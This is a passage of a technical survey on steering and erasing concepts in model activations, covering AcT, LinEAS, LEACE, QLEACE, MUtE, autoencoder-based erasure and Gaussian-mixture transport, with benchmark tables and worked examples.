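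They compared AcT with a version whose slope is fixed at 1, so it only shifts the mean, and with ITI-c, which adds a vector derived from a linear probe. For each method, they chose the layers and strength that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity on Wikipedia by less than 1. Each cell gives the share of toxic outputs, followed by MMLU accuracy.

| Edit | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
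| None | 4.17%; 53.1% | 5.80%; 65.3% |
| ITI-c | 0.74%; 52.6% | 1.60%; 64.7% |
| Mean shift | 0.54%; 51.6% | 1.38%; 64.7% |
| AcT | 0.56%; 51.3% | 1.35%; 64.5% |

AcT and the mean shift both removed most of the toxicity, and AcT's fitted slopes added almost nothing. In the GPT-2 experiment by Singh and colleagues, matching the full covariance reduced toxicity well below the level that the mean shift reached. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the larger gain from matching the full covariance to correlations between coordinates.

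How AcT summarises a sentence mattered more. Averaging values over tokens reduced Gemma's toxic share to 0.70% and lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.2 points. Using only the last token's values reduced the toxic share further, to 0.47%, but lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.6 points.

The slopes were more useful for adding a concept. For each of seven concepts, including "football", "cloud" and "baby", Rodríguez and colleagues collected 700 sentences that contained it and 700 that contained other concepts. They mapped the second set onto the first, had Gemma generate text, and used Llama 3 to judge the results. AcT worked best at a strength of about 1, where the concept appeared in a median of 87% of the generations. The mean shift peaked at about 2.5, well past full transport. After tuning, ITI-c matched AcT's results at a strength of about 5, but its best strength against toxicity in Gemma had been 8.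 AcT's advantage here was that its best strength was predictable.

AcT also made the models somewhat more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of questions on which the model ranked the correct answer highest rose from 21.1% to 26.0% in Gemma and from 25.5% to 33.2% in Llama. With the mean shift, it rose to 25.1% in Gemma and 32.9% in Llama.

For images, Rodríguez and colleagues used a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1 Schnell. They fitted maps from 2,048 ordinary captions to the same captions with style words added, such as "watercolor" or "cyberpunk", and tested the maps on 512 other captions. In Stable Diffusion XL, the share of images that a classifier recognised as having the style rose from about 12% to about 95%. The images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original caption.

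They also tried to suppress pink elephants, white bears and gorillas. Image generators often draw a pink elephant when the prompt says there shouldn't be one, so each test caption said the concept should be absent. AcT removed the unwanted concept more effectively than ITI-c and preserved more of the rest of the image. However, the tests measured only the presence of the concept and similarity to the original caption, which don't show whether the generator can still draw an ordinary grey elephant.

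### What separate coordinates leave out

Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that treating coordinates independently is a simplification, made to save computation and memory. A small example shows how much it can miss. The target concept's activations follow a two-coordinate Gaussian distribution, where each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is $+0.9$. The reference has the same means and variances but a correlation of $-0.9$. The two distributions form identical narrow ellipses, with the target along the rising diagonal and the reference along the falling diagonal.

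Each coordinate on its own has the same distribution in both clouds. AcT would therefore fit a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 to each (apart from sampling error) and leave every activation where it was. Storing full quantile functions wouldn't help, because they too are identical. The clouds are nevertheless far apart. Along the two diagonals, the target has variances 1.9 and 0.1, while the reference has 0.1 and 1.9, so the squared 2-Wasserstein distance is

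$$2\left(\sqrt{1.9} - \sqrt{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 2.26.$$

A probe can multiply the two coordinates and label an activation "target" if the product is positive. It is right about 86% of the time, both before and after AcT's edit.

The full-covariance map would compress the target along the rising diagonal by a factor of about 4.4 and stretch it along the falling one by the same factor. AcT cannot do this because pairing sorted values never gives a negative slope, and multiplying coordinates by positive numbers leaves the correlations between them unchanged.

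Editing several layers can sometimes correct the omission. If a later layer computes the sum of the two coordinates, that sum has variance 3.8 for the target and 0.2 for the reference, and AcT can rescale it there. But this works only if the network combines the coordinates in a suitable way. Even then, the concept remains in the original layer.

### Learning the layers together

AcT fits each layer's edit without accounting for its effect on later layers. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) proposed LinEAS, which also uses one slope and one intercept per coordinate but learns them for all layers at once. It runs the source sentences through the edited network and the reference sentences through the original one. For each coordinate of each layer, it sorts the two lists of activations and calculates the squared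 one-dimensional transport distance between them. Gradient descent then adjusts all the slopes and intercepts to reduce the sum of these distances. Training can therefore change an early layer's edit to reduce the distances in later layers, but the loss still doesn't account for correlations between coordinates within a layer.

LinEAS can also add a sparsity penalty, which favours leaving coordinates alone. If $\omega_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ hold the slopes and intercepts for layer $\ell$, the simplest form is

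$$R_1 = \sum_\ell \left( \|\omega_\ell - \mathbf{1}\|_1 + \|b_\ell\|_1 \right),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up absolute values. A coordinate with slope 1 and intercept 0 contributes nothing, and the penalty pushes many coordinates to exactly those values. A second term groups the coordinates of each layer, so that the optimiser can leave a whole layer unedited.

Rodríguez and colleagues tested LinEAS on toxicity without the sparsity penalty, using only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, then repeated the test with 1,024 of each. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations on a demanding set of 2,546 prompts, with each method applied to its best type of layer.

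| Model | No edit | AcT, 32 | LinEAS, 32 | AcT, 1,024 | LinEAS, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.4 | 7.8 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 18.6 | 11.1 | 12.1 | 9.4 | 9.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 23.1 | 13.9 | 12.7 | 11.6 | 12.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 25.2 | 16.0 | 15.4 | 13.6 | 13.9 |

With 32 sentences, LinEAS did better than AcT on three of the four models, though the gap was large only on Gemma. With 1,024 sentences, AcT was slightly ahead on every model except Gemma. Rodríguez and colleagues say LinEAS has a large lead over all other methods in the larger test, but these figures don't support that.

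The evidence for robustness is stronger. Applying AcT after the normalisation layers of DeepSeek 7B raised toxicity on the easier set of prompts from 4.3% to 5.6%, whereas applying LinEAS at the same place reduced it to 2.3%. Ten people also compared edited images for 100 combinations of prompt and style, and preferred LinEAS to AcT and ITI-c in about 63% of cases.

### Weighting the examples

AcT and LinEAS give every example sentence the same weight, even if it barely expresses the concept. *Steering by Influence*, from October 2026, proposes giving more weight to the clearest examples. It finds them using influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if an example had more weight in training.

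The procedure starts with prompts that each have two possible endings, one with the concept and one without. For "giraffe", for instance, a sentence about something tall outside a window could end with a giraffe or a cloud. Let $q$ be the average direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to favour the endings with the concept. The influence of an example $z$ is then

$$I(z) = -q^\top (G + \epsilon I)^{-1} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z),$$

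where $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$ is the gradient of the model's loss on $z$ and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The matrix $G$ estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to each change in its parameters, using 100 extracts from Wikipedia. Its inverse gives less weight to changes that would disturb those predictions. The method calculates a separate score for each layer and turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

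The weights change the quantile matching. Suppose the reference values 4, 6 and 8 have weights 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, because the sentence at 8 is the clearest example. The source value 1 then splits equally between 4 and 6, while 2 and 3 both go to 8. The least-squares line through this coupling is $1.5x + 4$, compared with $2x + 2$ under equal weights. To suppress a concept, the method weights the source examples rather than the reference examples.

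The experiments used the weights with both AcT and LinEAS in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The first two columns of results give the share of generations containing the concept, for the seven concepts from the original AcT study. The last two give the share of continuations that a language model judged toxic. MMLU accuracy follows each figure.

| Edit | Concept, Gemma | Concept, Llama | Toxicity, Gemma | Toxicity, Llama |
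|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2%; 55% | 4%; 56% | 34%; 55% | 27%; 56% |
| AcT | 71%; 47% | 25%; 43% | 8%; 52% | 26%; 52% |
| Weighted AcT | 72%; 27% | 3%; 29% | 3%; 44% | 18%; 28% |
| LinEAS | 54%; 50% | 29%; 50% | 10%; 52% | 10%; 55% |
| Weighted LinEAS | 58%; 49% | 42%; 41% | 2%; 52% | 5%; 55% |

Weighted LinEAS produced much less toxic text than plain LinEAS with no further loss of MMLU accuracy, the best result for the weights. But when weighted AcT was used to add concepts, both models' MMLU accuracy fell close to chance, and Gemma's perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 32 to about 1,010.

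One possible reason is that the weights leave too few effective examples. If a single reference sentence had all the weight, every fitted slope would be 0, and each edited coordinate would take the same value for every input. Those coordinates would then carry no information about any concept, including neighbouring ones. Even less extreme weights can narrow the reference cloud and make the estimates noisier.

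### Sparsity and neighbouring concepts

A sparse edit can reduce general damage. In Qwen 7B, Rodríguez and colleagues increased the LinEAS penalty until the method edited only about 1% of the coordinates. Toxicity stayed about as low as with a full edit, while perplexity on Wikipedia and accuracy on MMLU both improved. The other 99% doesn't change at the point of the edit, although later layers mix edited and unedited coordinates.

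They also tested whether two edits interfere with each other, which is closer to the problem of leaving nearby concepts intact. They learned separate maps for "day", "night", "elephant", "football" and "fishing", then applied them in pairs. Both concepts appeared in 1.3% of generations with AcT, 16% with LinEAS and 19% with LinEAS plus the grouped sparsity penalty, so most of the improvement came from learning the layers together. AcT was better at adding one concept, at 82% against 73% for LinEAS without the penalty, so success with a single concept was a poor predictor of interference.

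The penalty depends only on the slopes and intercepts, not on activations from neighbouring concepts. If LinEAS edits a single coordinate with the line $2x + 2$, a lynx sentence at 2.5 in that coordinate still moves to 7, even though all the other coordinates stay fixed. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports a related problem. A gate trained on LinEAS's loss alone stayed almost fully open for every input, so the method needed a further penalty on changing activations that should stay the same.

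Sparsity also doesn't ensure that different concepts use different coordinates. Rodríguez and colleagues compared sparse maps for pairs of concepts and found that the maps' similarity correlated strongly with how related people judged the concepts to be. If that holds for animals, the map for "cat" will resemble the one for "lynx" more than the one for "parliament". The sparsity penalty would then protect "parliament" better than "lynx", even though "lynx" needs the protection more.

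Sparsity can also make complete erasure harder. Naowarat and colleagues found that BERT stores gender redundantly. The sparsity penalty discourages editing redundant copies that have little effect on the loss. LinEAS can therefore reduce toxic output while leaving enough information for a new probe to detect toxicity. The toxicity experiments scored only generated text, so they can't show whether the model no longer represents toxicity or just expresses it less often.

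## Erasing a concept by moving all its values onto a common distribution

To erase a concept, an editor has to move the activations for each of its values, or classes, onto one common distribution. Swapping the "cat" and "no cat" activations doesn't erase the concept, because a probe can still separate the two groups by reversing its answers. The editor can choose the common distribution, and a good choice reduces how far the activations have to move.

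### LEACE

The least demanding form of erasure makes only the class means equal. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived the cheapest affine map that does this for all activations at once, without looking at their labels. Let $\Sigma_X$ be the covariance of all the activations together, and let $\Sigma_{XA}$ hold the covariance of each coordinate with each class label (1 for members of the class, 0 for the rest). The edit is

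$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W \,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]), \qquad W = (\Sigma_X^{1/2})^{+},$$

where $^{+}$ marks a pseudo-inverse and $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the space that the columns of $W\Sigma_{XA}$ span. In words, LEACE centres and whitens the activation, picks out the part that lies in directions correlated with the concept, undoes the whitening, and subtracts the result.

Singh and colleagues relied on one half of the theorem behind LEACE, that no linear probe can beat the best constant guess when the class means are equal. Belrose and colleagues also proved the converse. If no linear probe can beat the best constant guess on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the class means must be equal. The differences between the means of $k$ classes span at most $k-1$ directions, so LEACE never has to remove more than that. It removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 parts of speech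 from BERT. INLP, an older method that repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes the directions it uses, removed 360 and still left the parts of speech partly readable.

LEACE replaces the values along those directions with their best linear prediction from the rest of the activation, rather than simply deleting them. Suppose that activations have two coordinates with mean zero, variances 2 and 1, and covariance 1, and that the class means are $(-\tfrac12, 0)$ and $(\tfrac12, 0)$. Setting the first coordinate to zero makes the means equal, with an average squared displacement of 2. LEACE also makes them equal, but it sends $(x, y)$ to $(y, y)$, with an average squared displacement of only 1. A retrained probe can extract the same information from $(0, y)$ as from $(y, y)$, but a later layer that already relies on the first coordinate gets an input closer to the original with LEACE.

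An experiment on LLaMA and Pythia, two families of language models from 2023, provides some of the best evidence that a smaller displacement does less harm. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer, fitting each layer's edit after editing the layers before it. They compared LEACE with SAL, which deletes the directions outright. In the 7B LLaMA model, the loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte of text to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, while deleting equally many random directions left it at 0.69. SAL did more damage in all seven models. Given the same activations, the two edits discard the same directions, so most of the gap probably comes from where they put the activation, though SAL also lacks LEACE's correction for the mean.

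Unlike the Gaussian optimal map, LEACE also minimises every weighted version of squared distance at once among affine erasers. The editor therefore doesn't need to know which directions matter most to the network, and the objection that squared distance treats all directions alike doesn't apply.

Its weakness is that it stops only linear probes. On BERT's activations for the labelled biographies, erasing gender cut the gap between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy on profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Retraining the profession classifier on the edited activations brought the gap back to 0.158. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) may help explain this. It reports that after LEACE, a concept can remain linearly readable among examples that share a second, correlated label, such as a profession. It also reports that the guarantee holds only for the data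 used to fit the edit.

### Moving every class to the barycentre

To stop probes that use squares and products of coordinates from detecting the concept, the editor has to equalise the classes' covariances too. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, derived the smallest edit that does this and called it QLEACE. It uses a separate map for each class.

Suppose that the editor has already settled on a common mean $m$ and covariance $S$. The Gaussian optimal map is then the cheapest way to give a class that mean and covariance, whatever the shape of the class. If class $i$ has mean $m_i$, covariance $S_i$ and a share $\lambda_i$ of the data, the total cost is

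$$\sum_i \lambda_i\, W_2^2\big(\mathcal{N}(m_i, S_i),\, \mathcal{N}(m, S)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ stands for a Gaussian. What remains is to choose $m$ and $S$ so that this sum is as small as possible. The distribution with the smallest weighted average squared distance to several others is their Wasserstein barycentre. For Gaussians it is again Gaussian, its mean is $\bar m = \sum_i \lambda_i m_i$, and its covariance $\bar S$ is the positive definite solution of

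$$S = \sum_i \lambda_i \left(S^{1/2} S_i\, S^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}.$$

This equation rarely has a closed-form solution, so Quirke and Belrose find $\bar S$ by iteration. The algorithm starts with a guess, computes the optimal maps from the guess to each class, averages those maps, applies the average to the guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. Each class then moves by its own Gaussian optimal map, $T_i$, with $\bar m$ and $\bar S$ as the reference mean and covariance.

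After this edit, no quadratic probe can have a lower expected loss than a constant guess. If the classes are Gaussian, the edit makes their distributions identical, so no probe of any kind can do better than a constant guess.

Take two equally likely Gaussian classes on a line, the first with mean $-1$ and standard deviation 1, the second with mean 3 and standard deviation 3. Moving both to mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ costs

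$$\tfrac12\left[(m+1)^2 + (s-1)^2\right] + \tfrac12\left[(m-3)^2 + (s-3)^2\right].$$

The minimum is at $m = 1$ and $s = 2$, where the mean squared displacement is $4 + 1 = 5$ for each class. The map $T_1(x) = 2x + 3$ moves the first class to the common distribution, and $T_2(x) = \tfrac23 x - 1$ moves the second.

The editor could also leave one class alone and move the other onto it. Each point that moves then travels a squared distance of $4^2 + 2^2 = 20$, for an average of 10 over all points. Moving both classes to the barycentre halves that average, because twice as many points move but each travels half as far, which quarters its squared distance.

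In this example, LEACE, an affine eraser that doesn't use labels, erases everything else along with the concept. A map $ax + b$ makes the class means equal only if $a = 0$, so LEACE has to send every activation to a single point. The point that minimizes the mean squared distance moved is the overall mean, 1, and that distance is the total variance, 9. This one-dimensional example exaggerates the problem. With two classes in 4,096 dimensions, LEACE removes one direction and keeps the other 4,095. The last column below gives the accuracy of the best possible probe after each edit.

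| Edit | Needs the class | Average squared displacement | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 0 | 87% |
| Shift both means to 1 | yes | 4 | 74% |
| Move both classes to the barycentre | yes | 5 | 50% |
| Affine map without labels | no | 9 | 50% |
| Move one class onto the other | yes | 10 | 50% |

### The price of knowing the class

The barycentre edit moves activations less overall than the affine one because it can send identical activations to different values depending on their class. An activation of 0 moves to 3 if it came from the first class and to $-1$ if it came from the second. The editor needs to know each activation's class, which it can look up in a labelled dataset but has to predict in a running network.

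The best predictor in the example assigns an activation to the first class if it lies between about $-3.67$ and 0.67, and it is right 87% of the time. If the editor uses this predictor, an activation just below 0.67 moves to about 4.35 and one just above it moves to about $-0.55$, so neighbouring activations end up far apart. The edit also doesn't fully erase the concept, because misclassified activations move to the wrong places, and a new probe can use the resulting pattern to predict the class with about 60% accuracy.

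Using true labels also carries a risk, because a map that depends on the label can add information about the class, whereas a fixed map that takes only the activation as input can't. Suppose the activations in the example were all whole numbers. $T_1$ would turn them into odd whole numbers, while $T_2$ would turn two-thirds of them into fractions. Any fraction would then have to come from the second class, even though the two classes' means and variances agree.

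Quirke and Belrose saw this happen with real data. They edited the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained networks to classify the results. They measured difficulty by the area under the curve of validation loss against the amount of training data, so a lower number means the classes were easier to learn. The last column shows results for a variant of QLEACE that applies one map to every class.

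| Network | Unedited | LEACE | QLEACE | One-map variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 | 8.94 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 | 6.83 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 | 8.67 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 | 4.92 |

QLEACE made learning harder for the first three networks but far easier for ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network. Quirke and Belrose call the second result backfiring. Pixel values lie in a fixed range, and each class's map distorts that range into a different shape, which a capable network can learn to recognise. ConvNeXt V2 took time to learn these shapes, and its loss stayed high for about 16 passes through the data before falling sharply.

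The one-map variant applies LEACE and then deletes the directions in which the class covariances differ most. It can't inject label information, but it leaves some quadratic information behind. Quirke and Belrose recommend caution with all their quadratic methods. They trained their networks from scratch on the edited data, whereas the later layers of a finished language model aren't trained on the edited activations. Backfiring is therefore mainly a risk when someone trains a new classifier or probe on those activations.

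### How much can survive perfect erasure

LEACE and QLEACE both minimise squared displacement, each within its own family of maps. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* measures preservation in bits instead. If the edited activation $Z$ is completely independent of the concept $A$, then *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* shows that

$$I(Z;X) \le H(X \mid A).$$

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the activation that remains when the class is known. Suppose two classes are equally likely, and each has two equally likely activations, $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the first and $x_3$ and $x_4$ for the second. The activation carries 2 bits of information and the class accounts for 1 of them, so erasure can preserve at most 1 bit. Sending $x_1$ and $x_3$ to one point and $x_2$ and $x_4$ to another preserves exactly 1 bit.

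An edit reaches the limit on preserved information when the edited activation and the class together determine the original. A deterministic map can do this only if the classes have the same list of probabilities, in any order. Random maps can reach the limit in other cases too if they have enough output points, although *Fundamental Limits* concludes that it is then out of reach. For example, suppose one class contains $x_1$ and $x_2$, with probability 1/2 each, and the other contains $x_3$ and $x_4$, with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. A random map with three outputs can give both classes the distribution 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. It sends $x_1$ to the first output and splits $x_2$ equally between the second and third. It sends $x_3$ to the first output two-thirds of the time and to the second one-third of the time, and always sends $x_4$ to the third. The output and the class together still identify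 the original, so about 0.91 bits survive, which is the limit.

For unequal distributions, *Fundamental Limits* looks for the coupling with the lowest entropy, which scatters each activation least. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, but a greedy algorithm comes within 0.53 bits of the minimum. This coupling ignores distance. Of the six ways to move the cat values 1, 2 and 3 onto 4, 6 and 8, the sorted order and the reverse order preserve the same information, because an editor can undo either, but the sorted order has a lower transport cost. Information is a reasonable measure when the edited activations go to a new classifier, which can learn any rearrangement. The damage from SAL suggests that the later layers of an already trained network can't adapt in this way.

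The theory also assumes that no activation can belong to more than one class. The two classes on the line overlap, so an edit based only on the activation can't treat each class correctly. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an edit can't stop every nonlinear probe from detecting the concept with a reasonable amount of computation unless it also destroys other information. In the worst case, an activation could contain the concept in encrypted form, and an editor who can't decode it is unlikely to be able to remove it without damaging other information.

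### MUtE

Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, published in September, extended this approach to continuous activations. The name stands for "Maximum Utility-preserving Erasure". For each class $i$, the method builds an invertible map $f_i$ that carries the class towards a shared distribution. Since the maps are invertible, they also produce counterfactuals. To turn an activation from class $i$ into one from class $j$, the editor applies

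$$x \mapsto f_j^{-1}\big(f_i(x)\big).$$

In the one-dimensional example, the maps to a standard Gaussian are $f_1(x) = x + 1$ for the first class and $f_2(x) = (x-3)/3$ for the second. Erasing the concept moves an activation of 0 from the first class to $f_1(0) = 1$. Applying the inverse of $f_2$ then moves it to $3 \cdot 1 + 3 = 6$, its corresponding value in the second class.

Saillenfest constructs the maps by iterative Gaussianization. Each round rotates all the activations in the same way, then applies a quantile map to every coordinate, separately for each class, so that the coordinate follows a standard Gaussian. The rotations reveal correlations that examining each original coordinate separately would miss. Quantile maps alone could not remove the difference between the two clouds with correlations of $+0.9$ and $-0.9$, but applying them once after a 45-degree rotation turns both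 into the same circular cloud. Real activations needed between 70 and 150 rounds.

MUtE matches distributions but doesn't minimise a transport cost. Its first round aligns the class medians, which moves the counterfactuals roughly along the difference in means. In one dimension, the resulting map from one class to the other has the lowest transport cost. In higher dimensions, mapping through an isotropic distribution can amount to whitening and recolouring, which moves points further than the optimal map between Gaussians.

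MUtE fits its maps using true labels but uses a classifier's prediction to choose which map to apply. In synthetic data, Saillenfest found that misclassified points moved in roughly the opposite direction to the intended one, although a new probe's accuracy still fell to chance. Repeated fitting may correct some of the errors left by a single round. Saillenfest also derives a formula for the penalty due to misclassification, but the derivation assumes that activations sent through different maps never land in the same place, whereas erasure makes them do so. With the best predictor in the one-dimensional example, the formula gives a negative penalty for both classes, which would mean that misclassification helps.

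On the biographies, a nonlinear probe could predict gender from the erased BERT activations only 53% of the time, about as often as always guessing the more common gender would. Accuracy on profession fell from 80.0% to 70.2%, though it fell further with two older nonlinear methods, FaRM (55.4%) and KRaM (51.2%). In an experiment with GloVe word vectors, similarities between the vectors agreed with human judgements as well after MUtE erased gender as before, but only 19% of a word's closest neighbours (the nearest 1%) were still among its closest neighbours. MUtE kept more neighbours than FaRM (13%) or KRaM (10%), yet it still changed most of the local structure, which is where neighbouring concepts are represented.

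A test on generated text compares more directly with optimal transport. Saillenfest used the true labels to change the gender in the embeddings of 628 short biographies, then had another model turn the edited embeddings back into text. The table shows the share of gendered words that matched the new gender, and BLEU, which measures how closely the wording agrees with a rule-based rewrite. The last row is for text decoded from the embeddings of the rule-based rewrites.

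| Edit | Gendered words correct | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 46% | 61.0 |
| Gaussian optimal map | 65% | 60.5 |
| MUtE | 85% | 32.9 |
| Linear imitation of MUtE | 92% | 31.2 |
| Correct rewrites | 98% | 78.7 |

Saillenfest attributes the higher overlap of the first two edits to their changing too little, but that can't be the whole explanation, because correct rewrites change nearly all the gendered words and still score 78.7. MUtE must have altered a good deal besides gender. In one published example, it changed a mathematician's doctorate from the University of South Carolina to an "Eric University in Pennsylvania". A linear map fitted to imitate MUtE did as much damage, so the flexibility of the maps isn't the cause. A likelier cause is the way MUtE pairs activations across the two classes, which minimising transport cost would control.

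The fairness results were more favourable. When Saillenfest trained classifiers on a mixture of original activations and counterfactuals, MUtE and the Gaussian optimal map both reduced the gender gap from 0.171 to 0.099, but profession accuracy was 75.6% with MUtE and 73.3% with the Gaussian map. On the tweets labelled by dialect and sentiment, MUtE reduced the gap between dialects from 0.155 to 0.114, while the Gaussian map reduced it only to 0.144. The two methods had nearly equal accuracy on the tweets.

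### Erasure with an autoencoder

An eraser can also learn a single map for all classes, which avoids having to choose between maps at run time. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, published in October, trained a pair of neural networks for this. The encoder $e$ turns an activation $x$ into an erased vector $e(x)$. The decoder $d$ receives the erased vector along with the class $c$ and tries to rebuild the original. Training minimises

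$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \left|x_i - d(e(x_i), c_i)\right|^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{HSIC}\big(e(X), C\big).$$

The second term is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of dependence that is zero only if the erased vector and the class are independent. The decoder already receives the class, so the encoder doesn't have to store it. The squared distance is measured from the original vector to its reconstruction rather than to the erased vector, so the method doesn't minimise a transport cost, and the erased vectors can be far from the originals.

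Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and independence is exact, then $I(X; e(X)) = H(X \mid C)$, the same limit as in *Fundamental Limits*. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation and that the activation determines its class. They acknowledge that training may not reach the ideal conditions, and that perfect erasure and perfect preservation conflict when the concept is entangled with other information.

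In BERT's activations for the biographies, the method reduced a probe's accuracy on gender to about 56% and kept accuracy on profession at about 74%. At the same level of erasure, Obliviator, which Simai and colleagues regard as the strongest earlier nonlinear method, kept profession accuracy at about 56%, or 61% when it could use profession labels. MUtE reduced gender accuracy to 53% and kept profession accuracy at 70%, but these figures come from different probes, so they don't show which method is better. On Llama 3.2 1B, the autoencoder kept profession accuracy at 81% at a setting where a probe could still predict gender 63% of the time, compared with about 56% on BERT.

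The decoder can switch a concept as well as help to erase it, because it accepts any class. To make text from Qwen2.5 7B less toxic, Simai and colleagues changed each final-layer activation $h$ to

$$h + \beta\,\big[d(e(h), c') - d(e(h), c)\big],$$

where $c$ is "toxic", $c'$ is "non-toxic" and $\beta$ sets the strength. Taking the difference between two reconstructions cancels some of the decoder's errors and keeps the rest of $h$ in place. Simai and colleagues compared the edit with MiMiC, which uses the Gaussian optimal map, at strengths where the continuations stayed equally close to the topic of the prompt. At a mild setting, the toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.074 with the autoencoder and 0.078 with MiMiC, and perplexity rose from 3.44 to 3.81 and 3.94. At the strongest setting, both reduced toxicity to 0.018, with perplexities of 6.86 and 7.66. The learned map was thus somewhat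 gentler on fluency, but it removed hardly any more toxicity than the affine map.

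## Concepts that form several clusters

Simple edits fail completely for some arrangements of activations. Suppose the target concept's activations form two clusters centred at $(0,0)$ and $(10,0)$, and the reference activations form two clusters centred at $(0,2)$ and $(10,-2)$, with equal weight on the clusters in each pair. To match the reference, the first target cluster has to move up by 2 and the second down by 2. Both sets of activations have mean $(5,0)$, so the difference in means is zero and adding it changes nothing.

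AcT, which edits each coordinate separately, doesn't help either. If every cluster has variance 1 in each direction, AcT stretches the second coordinate by a factor of about 2.2, which makes both clusters taller but leaves their centres in place. The Gaussian optimal map does much better, because its change to the second coordinate can depend on the first. It sends the two centres to about $(0.01, 1.84)$ and $(9.99, -1.84)$, although it also tilts the clusters. It fails when we add a third pair of clusters, with the target at $(20,0)$ and the reference at $(20,2)$, because an affine map keeps collinear points collinear and so can't move the three centres up, down and up again.

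### Transport between Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of Gaussian distributions, which are called its components. Let the target concept and the reference be the mixtures

$$\mu = \sum_k p_k\, \mathcal{N}(a_k, \Sigma_k), \qquad \nu = \sum_l q_l\, \mathcal{N}(b_l, \Gamma_l).$$

Each component has its own mean and covariance, and the weights on each side add up to 1. In general, no closed formula gives the cheapest coupling between two mixtures. Delon and Desolneux (2019), in *A Wasserstein-type distance in the space of Gaussian Mixture Models*, made the problem tractable by allowing only couplings that are themselves Gaussian mixtures over pairs $(x,y)$. It then reduces to a small discrete problem between components:

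$$MW_2^2(\mu,\nu) = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{k,l} \gamma_{kl}\, W_2^2\big(\mathcal{N}(a_k,\Sigma_k),\, \mathcal{N}(b_l,\Gamma_l)\big).$$

The table $\gamma$ is a coupling between the weights $p_k$ and $q_l$. The Gaussian formula gives the squared distance between each pair of clusters, and the Gaussian optimal map moves the mass within each matched pair. In the example, the squared distance is 4 for the vertical routes and 104 for the crossed ones. The best table sends half of the mass along each vertical route, for an average squared distance of 4.

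The size of this problem depends on the number of components and not on the dimension, which suits activations with thousands of coordinates. However, the transport cost can exceed the true minimum, because restricting couplings to Gaussian mixtures usually excludes the optimal one, as Delon and Desolneux show. If the target distribution has a density, the optimal coupling comes from a map. For that coupling to be a Gaussian mixture, the map's graph would have to consist of flat pieces. A Gaussian has no edge, so each piece would extend over the whole space, and the map would have to be affine everywhere. Delon and Desolneux also prove that $MW_2$ exceeds $W_2$ by at most a term that depends only on the components' covariances. The restriction therefore adds little to the distance when the clusters are tight compared with the distances between them.

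### From a coupling to a map

The best table may split one cluster's mass between several destinations, but an edit needs a single output for each activation. The barycentric projection of a coupling provides one by sending each source point to the average of its destinations. This map minimizes the mean squared distance to the destinations for a given coupling.

However, averaging can produce points that don't resemble the reference. When the cat values 1, 2 and 3 are moved onto a reference with only the values 4 and 8, the optimal coupling sends half the mass at 2 to 4 and half to 8. The barycentric projection averages these destinations and sends 2 to 6, where the reference has no mass. The edited values have the right mean, 6, but a variance of 8/3 instead of 4.

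For a mixture, the projection also has to allow for uncertainty about which component an activation came from. If $p(k \mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ came from component $k$, and $T_{kl}$ is the Gaussian optimal map from component $k$ to component $l$, the projection is

$$\hat T(x) = \sum_{k,l} p(k \mid x)\, \frac{\gamma_{kl}}{p_k}\, T_{kl}(x).$$

In the example with two clusters, an activation at $(0,0)$ almost certainly came from the first cluster and moves to $(0,2)$. An activation at $(5,0)$ is equally likely to have come from either cluster, so the two shifts cancel and it stays where it is.

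### CHaRS

Abdullaev and colleagues turned this theory into an editing method called CHaRS, after the title of their paper. It first runs k-means separately on the target and reference activations. This algorithm assigns each point to the nearest of $K$ centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. The centres, or centroids, replace the means $a_i$ and $b_j$, and each cluster's share of the points replaces its weight.

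CHaRS assumes that matched clusters have the same shape, so it doesn't need to estimate their covariances. The map within each pair is then the shift from one centroid to the other, $v_{ij} = b_j - a_i$, and the cost of matching two clusters is the squared distance between their centroids, $C_{ij} = |a_i - b_j|^2$.

To match the clusters, CHaRS solves an entropic transport problem, which adds a penalty for concentrating mass on a few routes:

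$$\min_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, C_{ij} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} \log P_{ij}.$$

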